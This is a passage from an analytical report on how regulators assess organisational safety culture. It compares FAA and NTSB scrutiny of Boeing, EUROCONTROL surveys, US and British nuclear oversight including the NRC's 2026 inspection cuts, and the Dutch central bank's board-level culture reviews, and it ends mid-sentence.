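The panel found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected both the ICAO and the FAA frameworks, so an inspector using a form like Bermuda's could have answered "yes" to much of the document review. But the panel thought Boeing had written the documents to satisfy those frameworks, and that the average employee couldn't tell from them what to do. Boeing changed its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 with no explanation except the words "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many people completed SMS training but didn't measure whether they had become competent.

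The findings about reporting are more serious. Employees told the panel that they doubted Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take safety problems to their managers. Some hesitated to report problems because managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate reports from their own part of the company. Boeing had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, aiming to protect its members from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but still saw room for retaliation through salaries and furlough rankings. Some members of the unit said that their assignments or their managers' behaviour had changed after they raised concerns.

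These habits would distort an SMS audit. An inspector can trace every report in the register from arrival to closure, but not a worry that a mechanic mentioned to his supervisor only in conversation. The FAA panel found that Boeing did not consistently enter such reports into its SMS. A short register could mean that there are few hazards or that staff don't trust it. The panel could find out which only by asking people who hadn't used the register why they hadn't.

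The panel's evidence has weaknesses too. The panel often writes that "some" or "many" employees said something, without giving a number. Non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary material out of the published report, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Boeing's two contacts handled every request, and the company arranged the interview logistics. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If Boeing's involvement had any effect, it probably made employees more guarded, which makes the reports of fear somewhat more credible.

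FAA staff told the panel of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the FAA team overseeing the company and the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority, without consulting either group. The panel also doubted whether the FAA could effectively oversee Boeing's SMS once the new rule applied.

### What accident investigators could and could not learn

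After the door-plug accident, the NTSB interviewed 15 production workers, quality staff, front-line managers and contractors about safety. None of them could explain what a safety management system (SMS) was or what Boeing's safety policy required. But knowing the vocabulary is a weak sign of a good culture, because a mechanic can always create a removal record and stop when unsure without knowing what an SMS is. The NTSB also remarked that some employees could describe parts of a good safety culture without knowing the theory behind it.

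The employees gave mixed accounts of speaking up. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but others were afraid of being seen as troublemakers, and few had ever used the formal reporting programmes. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it excessive, and nobody reported having to do work beyond their abilities. A team leader who worked on doors felt that he had faced reprisals after the accident, when the company was trying to find out who had opened the plug and nobody admitted to knowing.

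Fifteen people are a very small sample of Boeing's workforce, so the NTSB prepared a wider culture survey for 1 October 2024. About two weeks before the launch, Boeing's machinists began a seven-week strike that largely stopped production. In December the NTSB abandoned the survey because the answers would no longer describe the culture of September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture in this investigation. Delay weakens evidence about culture more than evidence about procedures, such as an alert from July 2023, which reads the same two years later.

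The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's whole commercial aircraft business, and use the findings to develop the SMS that Boeing must have by 2027 (NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*).

### What the FAA has done since

The FAA reacted to the accident mainly by watching production more closely. It halted the expansion of 737 MAX production, put more inspectors in the factories and began hiring more than 15 others. It also gave Boeing 90 days to write an action plan, which it described as necessary to "reset the safety culture at Boeing" (FAA, 2024). That September, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for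 the FAA and two for both.

Boeing and the FAA settled on six indicators of production health. They cover employees' proficiency, rework on defects that reach final assembly, supplier shortages, total hours of rework per aircraft, unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves final assembly, and how often products that don't match their approved design get through the quality system. Poor results are supposed to trigger a risk assessment. These are sensible measures, and hours of rework may well reveal a rushed factory sooner than a questionnaire would. But none of the six directly measures whether employees report problems or what happens to those reports, which were the expert panel's main worries. Boeing has taken other steps on those worries. It says in *Strengthening Safety & Quality* that it has strengthened confidentiality in Speak Up and started training new manufacturing and quality staff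 in SMS and "positive safety culture". This is the company's own account, and the panel thought completed training was an inadequate measure.

When the NTSB presented its findings in June 2025, the FAA replied that it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The FAA had already renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates are the final approval for a new aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks.

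In July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue these certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because over eight months it had seen comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued them (FAA (2026)). This was a fair test of whether Boeing could be trusted with that task, and few regulators can make such a clean comparison. It provides little evidence about whether a worker in Renton would now report a missing bolt. The FAA says it will continue to assess Boeing's SMS and safety culture closely, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it will judge the culture.

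### Europe's voluntary surveys

In European air traffic control, culture assessment is separate from enforcement. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, runs a voluntary safety culture programme for each country's air traffic service providers. *Development of a methodology for understanding and enhancing safety culture* explains how researchers built the programme's questionnaire. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 52 staff at four providers to find out which themes mattered in air traffic control, and tested the questions on 537 people in four countries.

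Assessors first seek the support of senior managers and staff. Employees then fill in an anonymous questionnaire. Barry Kirwan, who describes the programme from the inside in *Through the looking glass*, writes that at least 30% of the intended group must take part, and he presents the survey as a way for leaders to hear what staff really think. Workshops and focus groups follow, and SKYbrary's *Assessing Safety Culture in ATM* also lists interviews and site visits. The stated aim is a shared understanding of the organisation's strengths and weaknesses, so that it can decide whether it wants to change.

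More than 30 national providers have used the programme, and LSE's *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry* reports over 30,000 survey responses and 1,000 focus-group participants. Providers can therefore compare themselves with others, which no single investigation of Boeing could allow. They also meet at yearly workshops to exchange practices. In *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*, providers report benefits from help with known problems to a change in the organisation's culture, although some want a different approach to the surveys. According to CANSO, an industry programme now uses a shorter version with 16 questions, which the Austrian and Swiss providers picked from the original in 2021.

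Anonymity and the lack of penalties probably make people more candid, but they also limit what a government can do with the results. A provider that dislikes its results can decide that change isn't desirable, and one that expects bad results may never sign up. With a response rate of 30%, the results could also leave out the views of the staff who trust the process least. Providers' praise for the programme is encouraging, but those providers chose to take part.

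The FAA is about to face a less voluntary audit itself. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided in mid-air, the NTSB criticised the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation. The inspector general of the US transport department has agreed to audit it, according to The Air Current.

### What each kind of audit can do

The main strength of an SMS audit is that the company knows what it has to show, so it can prepare honestly by fixing what the inspector will look for. Two inspectors with the same form and manual should agree on most answers, because they are checking whether a process exists and whether people follow it. If they find a gap in a system that Part 5 requires, they can name the provision the company has breached, and the FAA can insist on a correction. The expert panel had no comparable threshold for judging fear of retaliation, and a second panel might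 have judged the same interviews differently.

However, companies can easily satisfy clear criteria on paper. The 2020 law requires the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. An inspector can quickly confirm that the code includes this statement. While the panel was at work, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", but an inspector could not learn from either version how a shift manager treats an aircraft that is running late. The panel conceded that regulating how companies put such phrases into practice may be challenging.

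It got closer to an answer by looking at bonuses. Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022. That figure isn't a complete measure of Boeing's priorities, because safety also affected executives' pay in other ways, but the board chose it, and a culture auditor could ask the board why.

An SMS audit works from the organisation's records, so it is weakest where people have kept quiet. It can show that a risk assessment took seven months but may not show that everyone involved expected nothing to come of it. A culture audit can explore this, but it would be a poor way to find four missing bolts. SM ICG treats the two as complementary, and publishes a separate culture evaluation tool for inspectors and a guide that links the culture tool's indicators to those of the SMS tool.

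An SMS audit could help a culture auditor decide where to start. If one factory files far fewer hazard reports than others doing similar work, she can go there and ask its mechanics what they did the last time they found something wrong.

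## How do nuclear regulators examine culture?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly waits until a plant's performance has declined, then examines its culture in depth. Inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) note signs of good and bad culture throughout their ordinary work. The NRC's approach gives a clear reason for each examination, but it can miss a plant whose habits are getting worse while its results still look good.

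### How poor results trigger an examination

The NRC grades each problem its inspectors find by colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. It grades companies' performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, the same way. It enters results above Green in a table, the Action Matrix, which it uses to set how much extra inspection a plant gets. The older rules below come from *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), an NRC staff paper that proposed changing them. The commissioners who head the agency approved the changes in January 2026, in *Staff Requirements* (2026).

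| Column | Results that put a plant there before the change | Results that put it there now | What the NRC does about culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green only | Green, plus any White finding the company identified itself | Inspectors tag findings with likely causes |
| 2 | One or two White in the same performance area | Any number of White | A follow-up inspection, without an independent judgement on culture |
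| 3 | Three or more White, or one Yellow, in the same area | One Yellow | Inspectors judge for themselves whether weak culture caused the problems or contributed significantly |
| 4 | Several Yellow, or one Red | The same | The NRC reviews an outside assessment of the plant's culture, then does its own work |

The performance areas are reactor safety, radiation safety and security. Only two plants have moved into column 3 since 2016, so most American plants have gone many years without an independent NRC judgement on their culture.

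Because of the Action Matrix, a company knows in advance what will bring culture assessors to its site, and it can't easily complain that the NRC has singled it out. The NRC has reason to value this predictability. Critics considered the system it used to rate plants before 2000 inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to a second NRC staff paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

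The drawback is that bad habits can persist for years before they cause serious harm. Boeing's internal audits had been finding unauthorised removals of parts for more than five years when the door plug blew out. On a scale like the NRC's, most would probably have been rated Green, the least serious level.

### Tagging findings with a cause

The NRC monitors culture to some extent even at plants with good results. When inspectors record a finding, they also record its most likely underlying cause. Until 2026 they chose from 23 causes: 14 about human performance, six about how the company finds and fixes problems, and three about its "safety conscious work environment", the NRC's term for a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns.

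Suppose a technician skips a step in a valve test because his supervisor gave him too little time. The inspector records a Green finding and tags it with a cause from the human performance group. Six findings with the same tag within 12 months make a "theme", and if the theme persists for three consecutive assessment periods, the NRC can declare a "cross-cutting issue". In 2015, the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six and also began counting themes across a whole group of causes.

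Plants rarely crossed these thresholds between 2015 and the 2025 staff paper. They did so six times for a single cause and 12 times for a whole group, and the NRC declared two cross-cutting issues. The old threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes, though half would have lasted only one assessment period.

NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting problems before the agency needed to step in. Some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high for the programme to be effective. The counts fit both explanations, because a company that fixes its habits after four findings looks the same as one that avoids a sixth by luck. The staff still wanted to keep the tags, partly because a 2023 review had found that plants with themes were more likely to decline afterwards.

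The tags also depend heavily on judgement, because many events have several causes and inspectors have to pick one. The 2025 paper notes that inspectors and companies spend more time on this choice as a plant gets close to a threshold. This is to be expected, since a company with five identical tags has good reason to argue that the next finding should get a different one.

### What the commissioners ruled out in 2004

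The NRC's commissioners chose to rely on indirect evidence of this kind. In 2004, two years after serious damage was found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, staff asked them how far the agency should go in overseeing culture. A 2005 NRC staff paper quotes one recommendation, which was to collect and analyse data on culture during routine inspections, separate assessments or both, as an early warning of declining performance.

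The commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected a regulation on culture and routine culture inspections. They told staff to keep monitoring the industry's own efforts and to make better use of information about the causes of inspection findings, according to the NRC record of the decision. They also told staff not to "use surveys of licensee personnel", meaning employees of the companies that hold operating licences. According to a later NRC summary, staff were to rely on inspectors' observations and other indicators instead.

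The commissioners explained the decision by pointing to progress by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that evaluates plants. If the industry was already learning to assess culture, the NRC could encourage it and spend its own effort elsewhere. A more general argument for restraint is that telling managers how to behave makes a regulator partly responsible for running the plant, which may make it harder for the regulator to admit that the plant is badly run.

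This argument is stronger against a regulation than against inspections. A rule requiring a "strong safety culture" would be hard to enforce consistently because the NRC would have to define "strong" and defend the definition in court. Inspectors who only asked employees about culture every few years wouldn't need one.

The case against surveys is even weaker. Employees might give a government questionnaire the answers they think are safe, but they might do the same with their employer's questionnaires, which the NRC does read. The ban was nonetheless still in place in 2022, when the NRC's main procedure for examining culture stated that "The NRC does not conduct surveys."

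### The company's assessment comes first

The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), better known as procedure 95003, applies to plants in column 4 of the Action Matrix. The company normally hires outsiders to assess its culture, and the NRC then decides how much of that work to repeat. If the latest assessment is more than a year old, the NRC expects a new one.

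The NRC prefers to get involved before the outside assessors start, while a poor method can still be corrected. Its own culture assessors may read the questions beforehand and the interview notes afterwards, but they generally stay out of the interviews and focus groups because their presence could change what employees say.

They then check the assessment in much the way that a referee checks a scientific paper:

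- **Independence and skill:** The assessors can't be employees of the company or operators of the plant, and they should have experience of assessing organisations, preferably nuclear ones.
- **Coverage:** The assessment should include every level of management up to senior corporate executives. It should also cover contractors and departments such as human resources and finance, which help to shape a site's culture even though they don't run the reactor.
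- **Response rates:** If the assessors hand out a survey in person to the whole site, they should aim for answers from 80% of it. For postal or electronic surveys, the NRC expects 60% to 70%.
- **Missing people:** If a survey leaves out the back shift, the NRC considers its results unlikely to be valid. If one department barely responds, the assessors should find out why.
- **Conclusions:** The results should follow from the data, and the company should explain any large difference from assessments in the previous five years.

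These standards are demanding. EUROCONTROL's programme for air traffic control, by comparison, accepts a response rate of 30%. The NRC also disregards comparisons with other sites or industries unless the company provides enough information to verify them, so a plant can't excuse poor answers merely by claiming that they are about average.

The NRC decides how much to do next based on its view of the company's assessment. If the assessment was sound, NRC assessors concentrate on how the company responded to the results. If the assessment neglected a particular group, they interview that group. If a survey was badly designed, they test its results with interviews and other methods, because they can't run a better one. The NRC considers a full assessment of its own only when it has little confidence in the results or finds substantial weaknesses.

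This arrangement saves the government a lot of work and makes the company pay for most of the evidence. It also limits the usual weakness of company-commissioned assessments, because the consultant knows that an expert will review her questionnaires, notes and statistics. But the company still picks the consultant, and she can meet every item on the NRC's list while asking questions that are a little too gentle, especially if she hopes for more work from the industry.

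### The NRC's own assessment

For a full assessment, the NRC adds trained culture assessors to an inspection team drawn mainly from headquarters and from regions other than the plant's own, so its members have less reason than the plant's usual inspectors to defend earlier judgements about the plant. The team starts with the failures that put the plant in column 4 and asks whether weaknesses in any of the ten traits the NRC uses to describe a good safety culture contributed to them. The NRC allows for the possibility that none did.

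At least two assessors collect evidence from each department. For focus groups, the NRC randomly picks participants from a department and divides them into two groups, each with a different assessor. If operators in both groups describe the same pressure to restart the reactor, the assessors can be fairly sure that neither of them suggested it. Control room operators and security officers are difficult to take off shift together, so assessors may interview them individually or in pairs.

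The assessors also observe people at work and count what they do. They may record how often supervisors mention safety before a risky job, or how often managers talk about deadlines compared with nuclear safety. People who know someone from the NRC is listening will probably mention safety more often, so these counts may make the plant's culture look better than it is. Counts from documents written before the inspection are more trustworthy. Assessors can check whether managers' emails stress production or safety, and whether annual performance reviews mention employees' safety decisions.

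Assessors also draw on records kept for other purposes. To judge leaders' commitment to safety, for example, they can use access records to see how much time managers spend in the plant. They can check how often staff exceed overtime limits and ask what happened to each department after a round of job cuts. They also review complaints about the site's culture that the NRC received in the previous year, and look at how people handled selected past events.

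Before the assessment starts, the NRC works with the company to tell employees why the assessors are coming and how to contact them privately. The NRC promises to avoid attributing information to individuals as far as possible.

The assessors look for results that agree across methods and people. Three patterns concern the NRC most:

- Senior managers behave in ways that clearly conflict with one of the traits.
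- One critical department, such as operations or maintenance, is weak in several traits.
- Most departments have some weakness in several traits.

A typical conclusion would be that weaknesses in operations contributed to the decline in reactor safety. This is more useful than a score for the whole site because it connects a group of people to a failure that the NRC has already documented. But because the assessors know that the plant failed, they may interpret ordinary grumbling about deadlines as a cause. Comparing the plant with a similar one that had not failed would help, but the procedure doesn't require it.

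The NRC warns that training sessions and personnel changes can help but are not enough on their own, and that some cultural changes take several years or longer. Inspectors may therefore have to return to find out whether the company's plan has worked. The team also reviews whether the NRC's own routine oversight responded properly to the plant's decline, but this part of the report is not public.

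This work takes less time than one might expect. The NRC plans on 3,000 hours for an inspection of this kind, including three weeks on site. It estimates 120 to 160 hours for reviewing the company's culture assessment and 80 to 360 hours for its own culture work. The low estimates total 200 hours, while the expert panel on Boeing spent more than 250 hours on interviews alone.

### What changed in 2026

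In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The commissioners have since approved several changes that affect how likely the NRC is to examine a plant's culture.

Inspectors now tag a finding with one of the three groups of causes instead of one of the 23 individual causes. The staff gave two reasons for this. Inspectors spent too long choosing among overlapping causes, and plants had crossed thresholds for whole groups twice as often as those for single causes, which the staff took as a sign that groups are better indicators of a cultural problem. The difference may just reflect the size of the groups, since a group of 14 causes collects findings faster than any one of them.

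The change could make a theme easier or harder to reach, depending on the threshold, which the commissioners have told staff to reconsider. It certainly makes a theme less informative, because "human performance" covers both rushed work and unclear procedures, and a company needs to know which problem it has. The staff acknowledge this loss of detail but consider it minor because companies investigate causes themselves. That is reasonable if a company investigates honestly, but culture oversight is also meant for companies that do not investigate honestly.

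**Three White findings in the same area no longer move a plant from column 2 to column 3.** When they did, inspectors had to judge for themselves whether weak culture was to blame. White findings that a company identifies itself no longer count, although the NRC still checks that the company has fixed the problem. NRC staff estimate that about 20% of White findings from 2015 to 2024 would have been exempt for this reason.

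The staff argue that the response to each finding should match its significance, and that a company should have an incentive to look for problems. They also note that no plant had moved to column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015, so the change would have made no practical difference over that period. But they admit that a plant in decline could now stay in column 2 for too long, and that the NRC would lose the independent judgement on culture that column 3 requires. Inspectors could separately inspect whether employees feel free to raise concerns, but someone would have to decide to order that inspection.

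I think the staff's reasoning is weaker for culture than for equipment. Three pump faults of moderate significance may be unrelated, but if a company overlooked all three for months, that suggests a shared cause in how its people work. Under the old rule, inspectors had to look for that cause.

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners raised the threshold for recording a finding in an inspection report. The NRC will now generally record a problem only if it actually affected safety, such as by causing an unplanned shutdown or making a safety system unavailable. A problem that only might have had such an effect counts as minor. The company must still correct it, but inspectors won't normally write it up as a finding or tag it with a cause.

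The staff want inspectors to apply the rules more consistently. The number of Green findings has varied considerably between the NRC's four regions, most widely in 2013, and training in 2015 only partly solved the problem. The new test should be easier to apply, but it excludes evidence that a culture auditor would particularly want. A skipped check that caused no harm can reveal as much about people's habits as one that led to a shutdown. The staff themselves expect the drop in Green findings to affect the system of causes and themes. The official who signed for one of the four regions declined to concur with the paper, and staff recorded a formal objection to the new threshold.

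The staff proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical two-reactor plant by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The largest cut in hours was to reactor safety inspections, from 1,145 to 797. The cut that matters most for culture was to checking how companies find and fix problems, following up events and verifying performance indicators, which together fell from 327 hours to 165.

The staff wanted to stop sending a team to each plant every two years to check how the company handles problems. Over ten years, inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the procedure that covers this subject, more than under any other. Twelve were White, and the biennial teams found none of those. The staff inferred that inspectors based at the plant could do the work during the year.

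Commissioner Bradley Crowell approved most of the plan but objected to this part. He argued in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that counting White findings misses the purpose of the team, which is to check whether the company's own system for catching problems works. If it does, serious findings should be rare. He also thought that people who don't work at the site every day should do the check, particularly because more problems would now appear only in the company's own records.

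The commissioners kept the team but cut it from four members to two and made its visits less frequent, according to the NRC's March *Staff Requirements* (2026). The team will visit every three years and look only at the company's system for correcting problems. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, lists a review of obstacles to the "free flow of information" as an optional yearly check. Inspectors at the site would presumably do that check, and they would have to choose it over other work.

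The commissioners also scheduled a large engineering inspection for every three years, although the staff had proposed every year. Crowell had said that an annual visit was essential. Based on the hours in Obadina and Siwy's slides, the total cut is about 42% if nothing else in the plan changed. The NRC (2026) estimated 38% when it announced the reforms.

The NRC's main justification is that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to an accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, unplanned shutdowns have run at roughly half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. Findings above Green have been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, partly because the NRC changed how it grades security problems.

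The figures for near misses and shutdowns are good evidence that plants improved under the old level of inspection, because they depend very little on how hard inspectors look. They don't show that plants will remain as safe with much less inspection. NRC staff concede that they can't calculate exactly how many inspection hours they need. One disadvantage they list is that the NRC may take longer to notice early signs of decline. A plant's culture could deteriorate for several years before its shutdown rate changed.

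The commissioners have asked for a review of the combined effects of these and other reforms, and staff may adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the NRC noticing the decline and choosing to act. For now, the NRC's method of examining culture in column 4 is as thorough as before, but it has removed one of the routes to an earlier examination and will have less evidence that one is needed.

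### Continuous collection in Britain

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) look for clues to culture without waiting for a bad result. They use nine "warning flags", which are categories of observable signs, good or bad. Inspectors log the signs they notice, and ONR follows the trend over time.

Suppose an inspector from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visits a site to check a crane. She hears a supervisor thank a worker for stopping a lift, and later learns that nobody has answered another worker's hazard report for four months. Neither observation would justify a formal finding on its own. But if inspectors who specialise in cranes, fire safety and radiation all record unanswered hazard reports over the following year, ONR has a reason to look further, even though nothing has gone wrong.

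This approach takes little extra effort, because the inspectors are already at the site, and it captures the harmless lapses that the NRC will now mostly leave out of its reports. Its weakness is uneven observation. A site with more visits will collect more entries, so ONR needs to allow for the number of visits before it concludes a trend is real. An inspector who has heard that a site is badly run may also notice the unanswered report and forget the supervisor's thanks. Logging good signs as well as bad ones helps with this, if inspectors make an effort to look for both.

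ONR can examine a concern more closely through a targeted assessment. Its assessors interview a sample of people, code what they say by assigning each remark to a category, such as "pressure from schedules" or "trust in managers", and report the results. Coding allows them to report how many people raised a subject and which teams they came from, whereas the expert panel on Boeing often gave no such numbers.

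ONR also differs from the NRC on surveys. It launched a survey tool in June 2025, and a year later over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites had used it. If sites use the same questions, ONR can look for departments that differ from similar ones elsewhere, which is difficult when every company writes its own questionnaire. The results still describe safety climate rather than culture, so they are probably most useful for deciding whom to interview.

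ONR's model suits a regulator whose inspectors visit often and know the site. It would be harder to copy in an industry without such inspectors, because a government can't establish a trend from a single visit. Similarly, the NRC's Action Matrix works only if inspectors already grade problems on a common scale.

### Outside reviews and required self-assessment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out independent assessments of safety culture. Its assessors can bring experience from other countries, and they have less of a stake in the result than a consultant who depends on the company for work or an inspector who has approved its practices for years. They can also examine habits that a whole national industry regards as normal and that a domestic inspector may share. But an occasional visit provides only a snapshot, and people at the site will know well in advance that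 the assessors are coming.

Canada requires nuclear operators to assess their own safety culture periodically, so even a plant with excellent results has to examine its culture. The NRC's system doesn't guarantee this. The weakness of self-assessment is that management controls the work and may not want to find problems. The regulator could reduce this problem by checking the company's samples, response rates and conclusions, as the NRC does for plants in column 4. Because the assessments are repeated, the regulator could also compare results over time and ask about any sudden improvement that came without a change in practice.

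### What each regulator can enforce

The NRC can't penalise a company simply for having a weak safety culture. Its 2011 policy statement is not binding, and the commissioners expressed concern in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2011) that there was little detail on how to put it into practice. But the NRC can enforce its ordinary safety rules, including the ban on retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. It can also take stronger action over a minor violation if the company committed it wilfully or failed to correct it.

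A finding about culture still has consequences for a plant in column 4. The NRC uses the inspection partly to decide whether the plant may keep operating, and to return to normal oversight, the company must convince the agency that it has dealt with the causes of its failures. If the agency has concluded that weak culture was one of them, repairing equipment and revising manuals may not be enough.

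The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches enforceable conditions to each nuclear site's licence. The standard conditions cover matters such as training, management arrangements and changes to the organisation, but they don't prescribe a level of safety culture. An inspector who finds that workers have stopped reporting hazards can therefore press the company to improve, but she normally can't compel it to do so unless she can connect the problem to a breach of a condition or another legal duty.

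Canada's regulator can enforce the duty to carry out a self-assessment more easily than it can enforce a good culture, because an inspector can check whether the company did the assessment on time. The IAEA can't order an operator to do anything, so its recommendations have an effect only if the operator accepts them or the national regulator decides to follow them up.

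## How do bank supervisors examine behaviour and culture?

Supervisors who examine bank culture have mostly concentrated on boards and senior executives, because the decision that ruins a bank may come from a dozen people in a boardroom who follow every procedure. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has developed a detailed method that includes sending staff to watch board meetings. Ireland borrowed the method in 2018. Australia held a one-off inquiry into its largest bank and made the bank hold more capital until it had dealt with the inquiry's recommendations. British and American supervisors have since moved away from this kind of scrutiny.

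### Why supervisors looked beyond the figures

Before the 2008 financial crisis, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, mainly checked whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet their payments. Governments responded to the crisis largely by tightening these kinds of requirements, and some added rules on risk committees and executives' pay. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), DNB's handbook for other supervisors, accepts that tighter rules were necessary but argues that they are not enough, because earlier rules had not stopped banks from taking excessive risks.

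The handbook quotes a British review of Royal Bank of Scotland's decision to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The directors had followed their formal process, but the reviewers found no evidence that they had analysed in depth how the deal could affect the bank's capital and cash. One former director later saw an element of "group-think" in the decision. A supervisor who checked only that the board had met and kept minutes would have found nothing wrong.

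Misconduct cases then gave supervisors a second reason to look at culture. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Learning to lead cultural change* puts global banks' misconduct costs in the decade after the crisis at more than $320 billion. In one case, employees at several banks manipulated Libor, an interest rate that lenders around the world used to price mortgages and other products. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, paid €774 million and described the employees responsible as rotten apples. DNB thought that leadership, strategy and incentives might have encouraged them. Because the scandal was exposed several years after the crisis, DNB also saw it as a sign that the underlying problems had persisted. That is weak evidence, because misconduct often comes to light long after it happens.

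De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, decided to study how groups behave, while other supervisors mostly tried to influence culture through individuals, for example by vetting directors or regulating bonuses. Sceptics inside and outside DNB asked whether studying group behaviour exceeded its remit and whether it was doing the work of consultants.

### Who carries out a Dutch review, and where

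*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how DNB built its team. Two members of its integrity unit spent seven months reading research on leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. From 2010 DNB recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in organisational change and two lawyers with banking experience. The team works separately from a bank's day-to-day supervisors so that it can disagree with them. At least two team members take part in every review.

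The handbook's text gives a total of 52 reviews by 2015, but its table lists 54: 20 of banks, 17 of insurers, 11 of pension funds and six of trust offices. By early 2017 the total was around 70, so the team was completing roughly ten a year.

DNB chooses most of the institutions it examines because it has concerns about them. At one midsize institution with a history of compliance problems, supervisors had already imposed a fine and required a stronger position for risk management, with little effect. They asked the culture team for help because they could not "figure out or grasp" something about the way people behaved. DNB has also run reviews on a single theme, such as decision-making, at several institutions at once.

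Unlike the US nuclear regulator, DNB has no published table showing which results will lead it to send psychologists to a bank. It can therefore send them because a supervisor is uneasy, but the bank has more reason to ask why DNB picked it.

### Starting with one decision

The team first reads about the institution's business, governance and incentives, then settles on a central question. At one large institution, supervisors couldn't tell whether the executives or the non-executive directors were in charge, so the team studied the non-executives, who stood between the executives and two main shareholders.

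The team then picks a strategic decision, such as an acquisition or a product launch, and reconstructs how the board reached it. The team asks directors who opposed the proposal, when the risk department first saw it and what changed as a result, because asking whether they welcome criticism would produce predictable answers. It can then compare what the directors say with the minutes.

Before collecting further evidence, the team meets the executives to explain its assumptions and to acknowledge that it is asking for openness from people who have no choice about taking part. DNB reports that directors often tell its staff more than they had intended. Schein's method depends on insiders who want to help, and DNB is trying to create some of that willingness even though participation is compulsory.

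The evidence comes from several sources:

- **Documents:** The team reads board minutes, scenario plans and other papers on the chosen decision.
- **Self-assessments:** Directors answer questions about themselves and the board, including their social skills and capacity for reflection. Some have sent a CV instead, or a letter saying that they didn't understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer.
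- **Interviews:** These are the core of the method. Interviewers ask what each person was formally supposed to do in the decision, what he actually did, and why.
- **Survey:** Employees at all levels may answer questions about leadership, communication and decisions, such as whether managers follow the organisation's stated values.
- **Observation:** Two members of the team attend a board meeting. They pay little attention to the subject under discussion and instead note who speaks, for how long, whom the chairman calls on and how others react.

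Interviewers also listen for repeated words. On one board, directors often mentioned "respect", so the team asked each of them what it meant. The team concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise each other plainly, and recorded this as a risk. Because the same word could have described a board that argues well and stays civil, the interpretation needs other evidence, such as minutes in which nobody objects to a weak proposal.

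### Can a board act for the visitors?

Watching board meetings is the most controversial part of the method. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, said the meeting supervisors watched felt completely normal within a few minutes. One banker told Conley and colleagues that supervisors believed a truly "macho" chief executive could keep up an act for only half an hour.

But others told the researchers that being observed changed how people behaved in meetings. One bank's chief executive said he had stopped a meeting to tell his colleagues that they were "acting weird". His board settles its disagreements before DNB arrives, in case the observers mistake argument for dysfunction, although DNB regards open disagreement as healthy. An adviser to banks said that some of his clients postpone sensitive subjects until the observers have gone.

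DNB admits that observing one meeting can't support major conclusions, and it uses these observations mainly to confirm what it has learned elsewhere. That is sensible, although what the observers have heard in interviews may influence what they notice. Reconstructing a past decision probably provides stronger evidence, because the minutes predate the review.

Another criticism is that the reviews focus too much on senior leaders. FRC's *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a summary from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, notes that the Dutch supervisors spend less time on how culture develops among staff lower down. One banker called middle managers the most important agents of change in a bank. DNB responds that a board's decisions largely determine an institution's future and that leaders pass on their preferences through example and reward. That justifies starting with the board, but a supervisor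 who looks no further can't tell whether branch managers behave as the board hopes.

### From findings to a difficult conversation

Each interviewer first sorts her findings into strengths and risks. The team then compares them and accepts a conclusion only if several kinds of evidence support it. Colleagues who did not take part challenge the team's reasoning, as do staff from the Authority for the Financial Markets, the other Dutch financial regulator. Both groups challenge the team again after it reaches its verdict.

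DNB considered a numerical measure and tried one in an early pilot, but abandoned it. It uses three categories instead:

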